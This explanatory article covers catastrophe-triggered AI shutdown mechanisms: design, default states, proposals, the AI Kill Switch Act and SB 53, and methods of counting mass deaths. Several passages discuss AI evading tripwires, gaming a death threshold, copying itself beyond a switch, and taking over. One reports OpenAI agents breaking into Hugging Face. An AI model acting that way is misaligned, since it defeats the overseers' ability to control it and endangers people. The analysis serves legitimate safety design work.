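# Automatic shutdown triggers that fire on detecting a catastrophe: design and failure modes

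## What a catastrophe-conditioned shutdown trigger is

A catastrophe-conditioned shutdown trigger, or catastrophe trigger for short, is a mechanism that detects a specified catastrophe, such as the death of a very large number of people, and automatically shuts down or destroys an artificial intelligence (AI) system in response. People write the rule and install the equipment in advance, so nobody has to make a decision when the trigger fires. Proposals for these triggers come from writers who worry that an advanced AI could cause mass deaths, and that by then the people with the authority to stop it might be dead, cut off or too slow.

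*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the term "shutdown safety valve" for any mechanism that automatically shuts a system down under some condition. Conitzer focuses on conditions based on the AI's own level of capability. A catastrophe trigger is also a shutdown safety valve, but its condition is an event in the outside world. Some homes in earthquake zones have a simple catastrophe trigger, a valve that closes the gas line when the ground shakes hard enough, whether or not anyone is home, and stays shut until somebody resets it.

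### The five parts

Suppose an operator runs an AI in three data centres, each in a different country, and wants it to halt if more than one million people die in any country within 30 days. A colleague would understand this instruction, but to automate it the operator has to supply a condition, sensors, a decision rule, a signal path and an action.

The trigger condition is the written definition of the event that should fire the trigger. Here it contains a number, an area and a period, and each of them excludes some catastrophes. If 600,000 people died in each of two neighbouring countries, the event would not meet the condition, although the total exceeds a million.

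The evidence comes from sensors, which might be death registries, hospital reports, satellite images or a group of people who check in at fixed times. None of these directly measures "a million deaths", so the operator also needs a rule for deciding from their readings whether the catastrophe has happened. The rule specifies how many sources must agree, for how long, and what to conclude when a source stops reporting. A rule that acts only when at least two of three sensors agree is a simple case of k-of-n voting.

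The signal path carries the shutdown decision to the machines that must act on it. If one computer decides for all three data centres, its message has to cross at least two borders, perhaps during the catastrophe itself. The operator could shorten the path by giving each site its own sensors and copy of the rule, but then the sites may reach different decisions, and one may halt while the other two keep running.

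The last part is the action, which could be to pause the AI, cut the power or erase the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). Erasing every copy of the weights or destroying the hardware is a self-destruct, meaning an irreversible shutdown. Cutting the power is much weaker than it sounds. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* that an AI can restart from the files on its drives once the power returns, so they make its stored memory the main target.

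### Kill switches, dead man's switches and tripwires

Writers on AI use several names for stopping devices, often loosely, and the differences matter for what can go wrong.

A kill switch stops a system when a person or authority decides to use it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) starts with the everyday version, the emergency stop on factory machinery. For AI, *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on interrupting autonomous systems, describes a "big red button" with which a human overseer shuts the system down or takes manual control. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes bills now before the US Congress that concern stops that people order. A human operator can use judgement, for example by leaving the AI running after learning that an earthquake has killed a million people. But a kill switch needs somebody who is alive, informed, willing to act and authorised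 to do so. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* distinguishes the technical means of stopping a system from the legal authority to order the stop. A catastrophe trigger also needs that authority, but earlier, when people agree on the condition that will fire it.

A dead man's switch acts when an expected signal from a person stops arriving. Hackaday's *Do You Have A Dead Man's Switch?* (2026) describes LastSignal, a program that stores encrypted messages and by default emails its owner every month. After enough missed check-ins, it tries the owner's emergency contact, and if that person does not reply either, it sends the messages. Governments have applied the same principle in plans for nuclear retaliation after the leadership's death, and the Soviet Perimeter system is the usual example. Such a device detects only the missing signal, which in LastSignal's case could mean that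 the owner has died or has stopped reading an old email account.

A tripwire is a monitor that stops a system when the system itself shows a specified warning sign, as an electric kettle cuts out when it boils dry. In AI, Conitzer describes these signs as dangerous "thoughts" or actions. He notes that the people who set the tripwire may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a version without an outside monitor, under the name "suicidality", in which developers program the AI to end its own functions under certain conditions, such as when its operation might cause substantial harm.

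AI companies are already building systems to detect and stop dangerous agent activity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would work without staff intervention.

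A catastrophe trigger differs from a tripwire in that it relies on evidence from the world rather than from the AI. A good tripwire can therefore fire before anyone is hurt, whereas a catastrophe trigger set at a million deaths cannot fire correctly until a million people have died. However, a catastrophe trigger does not depend on anyone's ability to read the AI's intentions, and an AI that had hidden its plans perfectly would still have to hide the deaths to avoid setting it off. An operator may also use a dead man's switch as one of the sensors in a catastrophe trigger. A group of people regularly sends an authenticated message, called a proof-of-life signal, meant to show that they are alive and consent to the AI's continued operation. Silence from the whole group then counts as evidence of a catastrophe but does not prove that one has happened.

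### The two default states

Every automatic shutdown mechanism needs a default for when no signal arrives. The system can stop unless it receives a signal to continue, or continue unless it receives a signal to stop.

Software engineers worked on this choice well before it came up in writing on AI catastrophe. *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, a paper by Sterritt and Hinchey from the University of Ulster and NASA, borrows the idea from biology, where many cells destroy themselves unless they keep receiving chemical signals to stay alive. The paper distinguishes three easily confused signals. A component sends out a heartbeat to report that it is running, or a pulse to report how healthy it is as well. A stay-alive signal confirms that the component is still working in the right context and should not self-destruct. The test case was a planned swarm of small spacecraft in the asteroid belt, in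 which a coordinating craft would withdraw the stay-alive signal from any worker craft that was damaged or disturbing the others.

In *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), Sterritt called death by default "strong" apoptotic computing and death on command "weak". He argued that only the strong form can guarantee safety in the cases that worried him, because a stop command may never arrive. For example, if a software agent carrying password updates has landed on a hostile machine, its owner cannot count on reaching it. He also argued that a robot that adapts may learn to ignore the command. This second reason supports the strong form less than it seems to, since a machine that can learn to ignore a stop command might also learn to keep running without permission, unless the part that enforces the rule is outside its control.

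A catastrophe trigger can make two kinds of error. It can fire when no catastrophe has happened (a false trip), or fail to fire when a catastrophe meets its condition (a missed catastrophe). The default determines which error a given fault produces.

| What goes wrong | Stops unless a signal arrives | Continues unless a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails on an ordinary day | False trip | No effect |
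| The link fails, or the senders die, in a catastrophe | Correct halt | Missed catastrophe |
| The senders forget, or lose their keys | False trip | No effect on an ordinary day |
| An attacker forges a "continue" message in a catastrophe | Missed catastrophe | No effect |
| An attacker forges a "stop" message on an ordinary day | No effect | False trip |
| Sensors wrongly report mass death | False trip | False trip |
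| Someone, or the AI, disables the halting equipment | Missed catastrophe | Missed catastrophe |

The case for stopping by default rests mainly on the second row. A disaster that kills a million people is likely to disable power stations and cables and kill operators, so the stop message is least reliable when it is needed. But stopping by default also causes needless halts when there is no disaster. Suppose each of the operator's three sites has a 1 per cent chance in any month of losing the signal for longer than the rule allows, and that these losses are independent. The chance that at least one site halts needlessly within a year is then 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. The operator can reduce this chance by allowing a longer silence, but if the limit is two weeks, the AI also runs for two weeks after everyone who could send a signal has died.

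The last two rows come out the same under either default because the default determines only what silence means. It doesn't protect against a false reading that the system accepts or equipment that no longer works. Sterritt also allowed for a milder response, which he called quiescence, in which the system goes to sleep instead of destroying itself. Quiescence makes stopping by default much easier to accept, because a false trip then causes an outage rather than the loss of the model.

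### Three purposes

Advocates want such triggers for three different purposes, and a design that suits one may be nearly useless for another.

One purpose of such a trigger is to limit a catastrophe already under way. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy take up an old argument, which they trace to Norbert Wiener and Vernor Vinge, that a machine may act too fast for people to respond in time. An automatic trigger removes the delay while people decide what to do, but not the delay in learning how many people have died. Halting the AI also helps only if the AI is causing or adding to the deaths, and if the harm ends when the AI stops. A pathogen already spreading, for example, would continue to spread. The operator's condition does not mention the AI, so a war or an earthquake would also meet it, and the halt might then shut down a system that rescuers were relying on.

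Another purpose is to halt an AI after its overseers are dead. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose a dead man's switch that activates by itself if no humans remain or if anyone tampers with it. They are responding to a worry they attribute to Elon Musk, that an AI could kill the people with the authority to switch it off, and to one from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that people could take bribes to sabotage the switches. The operator's million-death condition serves this purpose badly. The overseers may number only a few hundred, so an AI could kill all of them without coming near the threshold. The trigger could also fire when a million people die in one country while the overseers are safe in another and can still use an ordinary kill switch. A proof-of-life signal from the overseers would be a better way to detect their deaths.

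The third purpose of a trigger is to deter an AI from killing people. A trigger that fires before extinction can also protect survivors, but one that fires only at extinction leaves nobody to benefit afterwards, so it could help people, if at all, only through deterrence. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want the AI's eradication to be guaranteed if humanity is destroyed, so that the AI and humans both have an interest in human survival. Deterrence depends on what the AI expects to happen and whether it cares, so the quality of the equipment matters for deterrence only if it affects what the AI expects.

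### Where the proposal comes from

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's paper is the fullest statement of the idea in writing on AI. They assume that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, can modify any software, steal any key and hide on any device. They therefore put their "Kill ASI Switch" in a hardware component on every device, outside the reach of the main processor. Three things can trigger the switch: a worldwide radio broadcast, a message over the Internet, or a local dead man's component that has not received its regular "All-OK" signal. The device then enters a safe mode that locks the AI out but lets the owner keep using it as usual, and its memory can then be cleaned. Co-operative AIs could keep backups in protected "shelters", so even a global shutdown need not be permanent.

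The design combines both defaults, since the radio and Internet signals are commands to stop and the local component stops when a permission is missing. But the description of the switch is only three short paragraphs long, and it leaves out who sends the All-OK signal, how often, and what happens if the sender's transmitter breaks. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge other weaknesses. They think it is most likely impossible to detect such an AI reliably on devices without the special hardware, and they expect that its easiest way around the switch would be to persuade people to turn the feature off.

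A later post on an online forum about AI risk came closer to a trigger for mass death itself. Its writer, a self-described outsider to the field, proposed an "extinction switch" that would unplug all AI servers, including any that could train a replacement, once signals stopped coming from a large number of people around the world. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, would track the signals. The writer also raised several of the difficulties: an AI might leave behind a copy that restarts the servers, a rival country might trip the switch falsely as an attack, and a small enough model might run on a private computer that has no switch.

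The forum's moderators rejected the post under a rule against low-quality or introductory AI content. The moderator who explained the decision accepted the writer's thinking as a start, but objected that nobody knows how to program an AI to care about humanity being dead, and suggested working on how to get an AI to recognise reliably that a dead man's switch had been triggered. The objection only partly applies to this design, because the post proposed an external safeguard, and a relay that cuts the power works whether or not the AI understands why. However, the sensors and the decision rule, rather than the AI, then have to distinguish a dead population from a disconnected one.

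A later forum post argued that AI safety researchers had neglected "dead-switches". Unlike a tripwire, which may never fire, a dead-switch should always fire unless everything goes to plan. The simplest design in the post was a mechanical timer on the power supply to a cluster of AI chips, which an operator must keep resetting. The writer conceded that a superintelligence could get around any such device and recommended it for the less capable systems that would come before. One commenter replied that the switches work only on machines that have them, so somebody must first prevent the AI from copying itself elsewhere, and anyone who could guarantee that would probably no longer need the switch. This seems too strong, since a switch can be worth having against an AI that sometimes fails to escape, but the commenter is right that a switch on three data centres cannot stop a copy running in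 a fourth.

The idea has since reappeared in the 2026 debate over kill switches. In the blog post *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no Internet connection that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the Internet, and thereby to AI. He contrasts them with kill switches that leave the decision to government or industry.

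The direct literature consists largely of one speculative paper and a few informal posts, one of which its forum's moderators rejected. The local component in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's design and the switches in both forum posts act when expected messages from people don't arrive. Triggers that count deaths, like the operator's, have received even less attention. Most of the usable evidence on how such a device would behave comes from fields where people have built its parts for other purposes, chiefly nuclear command, industrial safety and mortality measurement.

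## Choosing the event that fires the trigger

Suppose an operator's rule halts the AI if more than one million people die in any country within 30 days. This rule could fire without a catastrophe. About 11 million people die in China in an ordinary year, or roughly 900,000 every 30 days, so a hard winter could push the count past a million. The operator meant a million more deaths than usual, but didn't specify that.

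### Writing the condition

A trigger condition has to specify what quantity the system measures, the threshold, the area, the period, and whether the AI must have caused the harm. The mistake about China concerns the quantity. A rule can avoid it by counting only "excess deaths", which are deaths above the number expected for a place and season. But the operator must also decide in advance how to calculate the expected number. If the system uses the average of the last five years, a slowly rising death toll will raise that average too, and the excess will look small.

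A trigger based on a count of deaths would also miss extinction through falling births, because a population that stopped having children would disappear without any excess deaths. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) catalogues ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killings more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

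A fixed number of deaths is a very different share of the population in different countries. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so all of them could die without meeting the operator's condition. A trigger set at 1 per cent of a country's population would fire at about 4,000 deaths in Iceland and some 14 million in India. The operator could use whichever threshold is reached first, but then a fairly local disaster in a small country could halt the AI everywhere.

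The region and the time window both determine which deaths the system adds together. If a disaster killed 600,000 people in late March and 600,000 in early April, a window tied to calendar months would split the toll, whereas a rolling 30-day window would count all 1.2 million deaths together. Lengthening the window at the same threshold never makes the trigger fire later, because the longer period contains the shorter one. However, it also allows more events to fire the trigger, such as a long war or several bad influenza seasons in a row.

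### What the million-death rule lets through

Even if the operator corrects the rule to count excess deaths over a rolling window, a country of 50 million people could lose 900,000 a month to famine, and be empty in under five years, without reaching the threshold of a million a month. Critch and Tsimerman describe how AI might cause a slow catastrophe like this without anyone intending to kill people. In their scenario, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture. In the largest countries, deaths would probably exceed a million a month at some point, but by then robots would do nearly all the work and hold most of the political power. Adding a clause with a longer window would help, such as one that fires at two million excess deaths in a country within two years.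 In the country of 50 million, that clause would fire in the third month.

Deaths can also stay just under the threshold. More than 150 countries have over a million inhabitants, so 150 million people could die within 30 days without any one country exceeding the threshold. A worldwide threshold would close most of this gap, but like any fixed number, it would still miss tolls just below it. An earthquake could kill 990,000 people only by chance, whereas an AI that knew the rule could deliberately aim for that number.

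The same problem is worse for a condition that waits for extinction, as a 2010 exchange on an online forum showed. One user proposed giving an AI the false belief, which no evidence could shift, that putting five volts on a certain red wire would turn human DNA into fluorine and do nothing else. In reality the wire would set off an explosive charge next to the AI's hardware, so an AI that decided to exterminate humanity would use the wire and destroy itself. A commenter objected that the AI might want to kill every human except one, in which case it would leave the wire alone and choose another method. The first user had partly foreseen this and suggested adding a false way to kill only about 5 per cent of people, but conceded that no list of such traps would be complete.

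The commenter's objection defeats any condition that amounts to "everyone is dead". It is a much weaker objection to the operator's rule, which would fire long before only one person was left. Raising the required number of survivors does not fully solve the problem, because an AI could keep that many people alive in captivity. Other commenters found gaps in the wording. A condition written in terms of DNA would fail if people had uploaded their minds to computers, and an AI that wanted human bodies as raw material would have no use for fluorine.

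An AI could also take control without killing anyone. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, two AI systems announce that they control the Internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows, and the survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the machines no longer need them and exterminate them. The operator's trigger would fire partway through the war. If people had surrendered at once, it would not have fired until the extermination. Changing the number of deaths required to fire the trigger cannot fix this, so the operator would need to measure something else, such as whether the AI still obeys instructions.

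Adding the words "caused by the AI" to the trigger would exclude wars and earthquakes that the AI did not cause, but someone would then have to investigate the cause, and the trigger would stay automatic only if a machine could do that. Whether the AI caused a catastrophe may be unclear even with all the facts. Critch and Tsimerman imagine national leaders who program their "red lines" into fleets of drones, which then escalate a border conflict until almost everyone is dead. The drones fought according to red lines that people chose, so whoever writes the trigger would have to decide beforehand whether such deaths count.

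Whether to include a causation clause depends on the trigger's purpose. The clause suits a trigger meant to limit harm done by the AI. But if the operator wants to stop an AI that has lost its overseers, the cause of their deaths hardly matters, since an earthquake would leave the AI as unsupervised as a murder would.

### Outcomes and precursors

Outcomes such as deaths and damage are relatively easy to define, and people can check afterwards whether an event met the condition, but they come late. A precursor condition is based on an earlier sign, such as an unexplained outbreak or the loss of contact with the AI's overseers.

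Triggering on an earlier sign of catastrophe can gain a lot of time. If deaths in an outbreak double every three days, the toll takes about 30 days to grow from 1,000 to a million, so a trigger set at 1,000 unexplained deaths would fire about a month before one set at a million. However, most unexplained outbreaks have nothing to do with AI. If natural outbreaks of this size appeared once every two years and one made by an AI appeared once a century, 50 of every 51 shutdowns would be mistakes. Loss of contact can also have causes unrelated to AI.

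OpenAI's monitor for dangerous agent activity uses a narrower precursor condition. According to Axios, OpenAI says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. That is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the warning time means little without the number of false alarms. A condition based on deaths would not have fired, because the breach killed nobody. OpenAI's monitor can use a somewhat ambiguous condition because staff can dismiss an alarm. An operator could apply the same principle by attaching mild, reversible actions to precursors and keeping severe ones for outcomes.

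### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines outcomes and precursors in legal language. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

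The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

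Only the second is an outcome condition. The other three require no harm, so unlike the operator's rule, they cover an AI that takes control without killing anyone. They are also much vaguer. Read literally, the loss-of-control clause could include a coding assistant that pursues a trivial goal nobody gave it.

The word "intend" can make the definitions too narrow. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments uses its machines to make and release a lethal pathogen, which kills most of humanity. The company is both developer and operator, and it intends the release, so if the machines simply obeyed, the event would fit none of the four definitions.

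The exception for testing creates another gap. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). Without such an exception, a company that provoked bad behaviour in a laboratory would have to report its own safety research. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents that breach as one of the problems the bill addresses. The sponsors could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test, and the bill does require red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured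 testing", so it is unclear whether the breach would count.

A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one would not be enough. This power is narrower than the statement from Lieu's office suggests, which describes slowing or shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Still, the Secretary would not always have to wait for deaths, because an AI's sabotage of a shutdown instruction would count as a covered incident.

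The response has to be proportionate. The bill asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures, from slowing the system or disabling one capability to suspending it or shutting it down. Companies might also have to move services that depend on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. Once a company receives an order, it must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

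A self-destruct trigger would be in tension with the duty to preserve the weights. That duty begins only when the Secretary gives an order, so the wording does not clearly forbid a trigger that erases the weights before then, but erasing them would leave investigators with little to examine.

Within 48 hours, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

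The bill would create an ordinary kill switch, with no automatic step. A person has to recognise the incident, the Secretary has to make a finding and choose to act on it, and the company has to carry out the order. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not have a button of its own.

Critics have focused on speed and incentives. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. The steps required before an order support his first point, at least for an attack that is over within hours. His second could prove wrong if customers or insurers demand more than the law does. Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a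 knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

The bill has not become law. On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

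### A lower threshold with a person behind it

California already defines catastrophic risk from AI in SB 53, a law it enacted in September 2025. The law's text, from the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, differs from the federal bill on almost every element of a trigger condition.

| | Operator's original rule | AI Kill Switch Act (death and damage clause) | California SB 53 |
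|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 1,000,000 deaths | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Region | Any one country | None stated | None stated |
| Time window | 30 days | None stated | A "single incident" |
| Role of the AI | None required | Its unintended conduct causes the harm | The developer's activity materially contributes, through an incident in which the model acts in one of three listed ways |
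| Consequence | Automatic halt | An official may order measures | The company must assess and report |

The three ways SB 53 lists are giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. "Materially contribute" is a looser link than "cause", so SB 53 can cover a terrorist who kills people with an AI's help. SB 53 also requires a "single incident", which is stricter than anything in the federal clause and would probably exclude the slow famine. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as under the federal bill, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

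California's threshold fell during drafting from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, according to two California Assembly analyses. Legislators can set thresholds this low because a mistaken report only creates some paperwork, and an official can look at the facts before ordering a shutdown. An automatic trigger set at 10 deaths would have to distinguish ten deaths caused by an AI from the roughly 170,000 deaths worldwide each day, with nobody to investigate them.

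## Detecting mass death from outside

No instrument can count deaths at a distance. A dead body emits no distinctive signal. It usually cools to the temperature of its surroundings within a day or two, and from above it can look like a sleeping person or a rolled-up carpet. Whatever death toll the operator sets as the threshold, the system has to estimate the actual toll from indirect signs. These include written records of deaths, and bodies and graves that a satellite can photograph. A sharp fall in lighting, phone calls or commuting could also mean that many people have died.

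Suppose the operator has corrected the rule so that the AI halts after more than one million excess deaths in one country within any 30 days. Whether the rule can work depends on how soon each sign of mass death appears and how many harmless events produce the same sign.

### Death records

Of these signs, only death registration is meant to count every person individually. A doctor certifies the death, a local office registers it, and a national agency adds up the entries. With good electronic records this takes days or weeks, but many countries have nothing comparable. When Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues estimated the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic for the World Health Organization (WHO), they had monthly national totals for only 100 countries, or 52 per cent (*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). These included 51 of the 53 countries in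 the WHO's European region, but only 6 of 47 in its African region and 2 of 11 in its South-East Asia region. The WHO usually receives routine death data once a year, some time after the year has ended.

Registers also contain spikes unrelated to any catastrophe. An office that reopens after a strike may enter several weeks of deaths in two days. The operator can avoid this by sorting deaths by the date they happened. But then the latest weeks always look too low, because some of their deaths have not reached the register, and the program has to estimate how many are missing.

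Even a complete register gives only total deaths, so the operator must subtract the expected number to find the excess. Msemburi and colleagues did this for 2020 and 2021. For countries with monthly totals, they projected expected deaths from earlier years, allowing for the seasons, and subtracted them from the recorded figure. For most of the other countries, they predicted the totals from data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of positive tests, lockdown measures and temperature. They estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide, with a 95 per cent interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. This was 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported.

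India probably met the operator's corrected condition in the middle of 2021, during a wave of COVID-19. Msemburi and colleagues put India's excess deaths over the two years at 4.74 million, and they estimated that deaths in the South-East Asia region, where India is by far the largest country, more than doubled at the peak. Their figures imply that the region would normally have had about 1.1 million deaths a month, so the excess in the worst month was above a million, mostly in India. Yet a trigger could hardly have fired in time, because India's official COVID-19 toll for the two years was only about half a million. The researchers had death records from 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and their paper appeared in December 2022, about a year and a half after the wave.

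Disputes over the expected number of deaths have little effect on whether this trigger fires. The team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, which they judged too high. After they dropped an adjustment to the earlier death counts and fitted a straight line instead of a curve, the estimate fell to 122,000. The difference is about 3,000 deaths a month, while the trigger would fire only if Germany lost a million people in a month.

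Missing records are a much bigger problem. Msemburi and colleagues found the greatest uncertainty in countries with no death data for the pandemic, such as Pakistan and Nigeria. The global totals are uncertain too. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, puts the world's excess deaths in 2020 at 5.89 million. The WHO estimate is 4.47 million, and the two uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The gap of 1.4 million is larger than the operator's threshold, although the estimates cover a whole year and every country.

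Some countries do much better. EuroMOMO, a European network that monitors excess deaths, publishes weekly results. *Excess all-cause mortality in the USA and Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Rossen, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2022) applied its algorithm to the United States and to 25 European countries or parts of countries. It was a retrospective study of two years, so it does not show how fast an automatic alarm would be. But a million extra deaths in a month would be several times the normal number even in the United States, and a weekly system could detect that from quite incomplete data if registry offices were still working.

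### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the official death toll stood at 64 for most of the following year. The governor raised it to 2,975 on the day researchers at George Washington University published a study his government had commissioned, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018).

George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* used death records from July 2010 to August 2017 to project how many people would have died without the storm. The researchers adjusted the projection for age, sex, season and each municipality's level of development, and lowered it to account for the roughly 8 per cent of the population that left the island. Recorded deaths between September 2017 and February 2018 exceeded the projection by 2,975,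 with a 95 per cent interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

Other methods gave different totals, all far above 64. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* cites a Harvard survey that put the toll as high as 4,645. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a later review of the estimates, which put it at 3,000 to 3,500.

The official count was so low mainly because it included only deaths that someone had attributed to the hurricane. Most doctors on the island had no formal training in completing death certificates, and some were reluctant to blame the storm because they thought the judgement subjective or feared liability. The death register's offices were damaged and had no power for some time, but the average delay between death and registration rose only from 12 days to 17. Most of the deaths were therefore in the register within weeks, while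 the official toll stayed at 64 for months.

Hurricane Maria gives the operator a strong reason to connect the trigger to total deaths and ignore official disaster tolls. It is weaker evidence that death registers survive catastrophes, because it killed about one Puerto Rican in a thousand and left nearly all the doctors and registrars alive to finish recording the deaths.

In a war there may be no working register of deaths. Paola Vesco and colleagues describe the problem in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). One monitoring organisation counted about 19,000 direct deaths from political violence in Sudan in 2025, while other research teams put the number above 70,000. The toll was still in dispute when the article appeared in October 2026, more than nine months after the year ended.

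### Graves in satellite images

Commercial satellites can photograph objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to make out a single grave. In Aden, a Yemeni city and governorate of about a million people, the authorities reported only 34 COVID-19 deaths between April and mid-September 2020. Koum Besson, Norris and colleagues (2021), in *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used satellite images to check the cemeteries.

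Researchers gathered 78 observations of 11 cemeteries, starting in July 2016, and identified new graves by eye. If an image was too coarse for that, they estimated the number of graves from the growth in the burial area. They then projected the earlier burial rate into the epidemic and subtracted it from the actual rate. They estimated about 1,500 excess burials by 6 July and 2,120 by 19 September. At the peak, weekly burials were 230 per cent above the expected number.

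The images revealed an epidemic that the official COVID-19 count had almost entirely missed, but measured it only roughly. *Alternative epidemic indicators for COVID-19 in three settings* gives the 95 per cent interval for the larger figure as 424 to 4,137. The local Civil Registry recorded 1,823 deaths in May alone, a much steeper peak than the one in the images. The images were also too infrequent for timely detection, with 78 observations of 11 cemeteries over four years, or about one of each cemetery every seven months. An operator could pay for more frequent images, but somebody would still have to mark the graves or train software to mark them.

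Graves are also easy to miss. *Date of introduction and epidemiologic patterns*, which used burial images from Mogadishu, Somalia, covered six cemeteries and left out five smaller ones, partly because plants hid the ground. And a cemetery can fill quickly without any rise in deaths, for instance after a neighbouring one closes.

### Bodies in satellite images

Cemetery counts are reliable only if the dead are buried in cemeteries. That condition failed in El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about 18 months. allAfrica's *New Yale HRL Satellite Evidence* (2025) describes satellite images showing possible signs that bodies were burned and buried in civilian areas, including near a hospital. A trigger that counted only new graves in cemeteries, as the Aden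 study did, would have missed any bodies disposed of this way.

Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab looked for the bodies themselves by comparing new images with older ones of the same streets. Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) covered the lab's first findings two days after the city fell. Images from 27 October showed body-like objects and reddish patches on the ground that were absent from earlier pictures. Nathaniel Raymond of the lab told ABC News (2025) that the objects measured 1.3 to 2 metres, about the length of a person lying down.

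By 28 November the lab had identified at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). The main innocent explanation was debris. Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* explains that the researchers ruled this out because the suspected remains were removed, burned or buried, while the debris was not. This test is sensible but slow, because analysts must wait for later images. African Insider reports that nearly 60 of the clusters were no longer visible within a month, so an operator who began looking in late November would have missed many of them.

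Satellite images of El Fasher provided the first evidence within about two days, even though investigators could not enter the city. But a trigger set at a million deaths needs a death count, which the images did not provide. The lab that analyzed them warned, in a report covered by TRT World's *New satellite images suggest 'mass graves' in Sudan's Al Fasher*, that the size of a mass grave does not reveal how many people are in it, because bodies often lie in layers. People killed indoors do not appear in the images at all. The analysts also knew which city to examine, whereas an operator waiting for an unspecified catastrophe would not know where to point the sharpest satellites, which photograph only small areas at a time.

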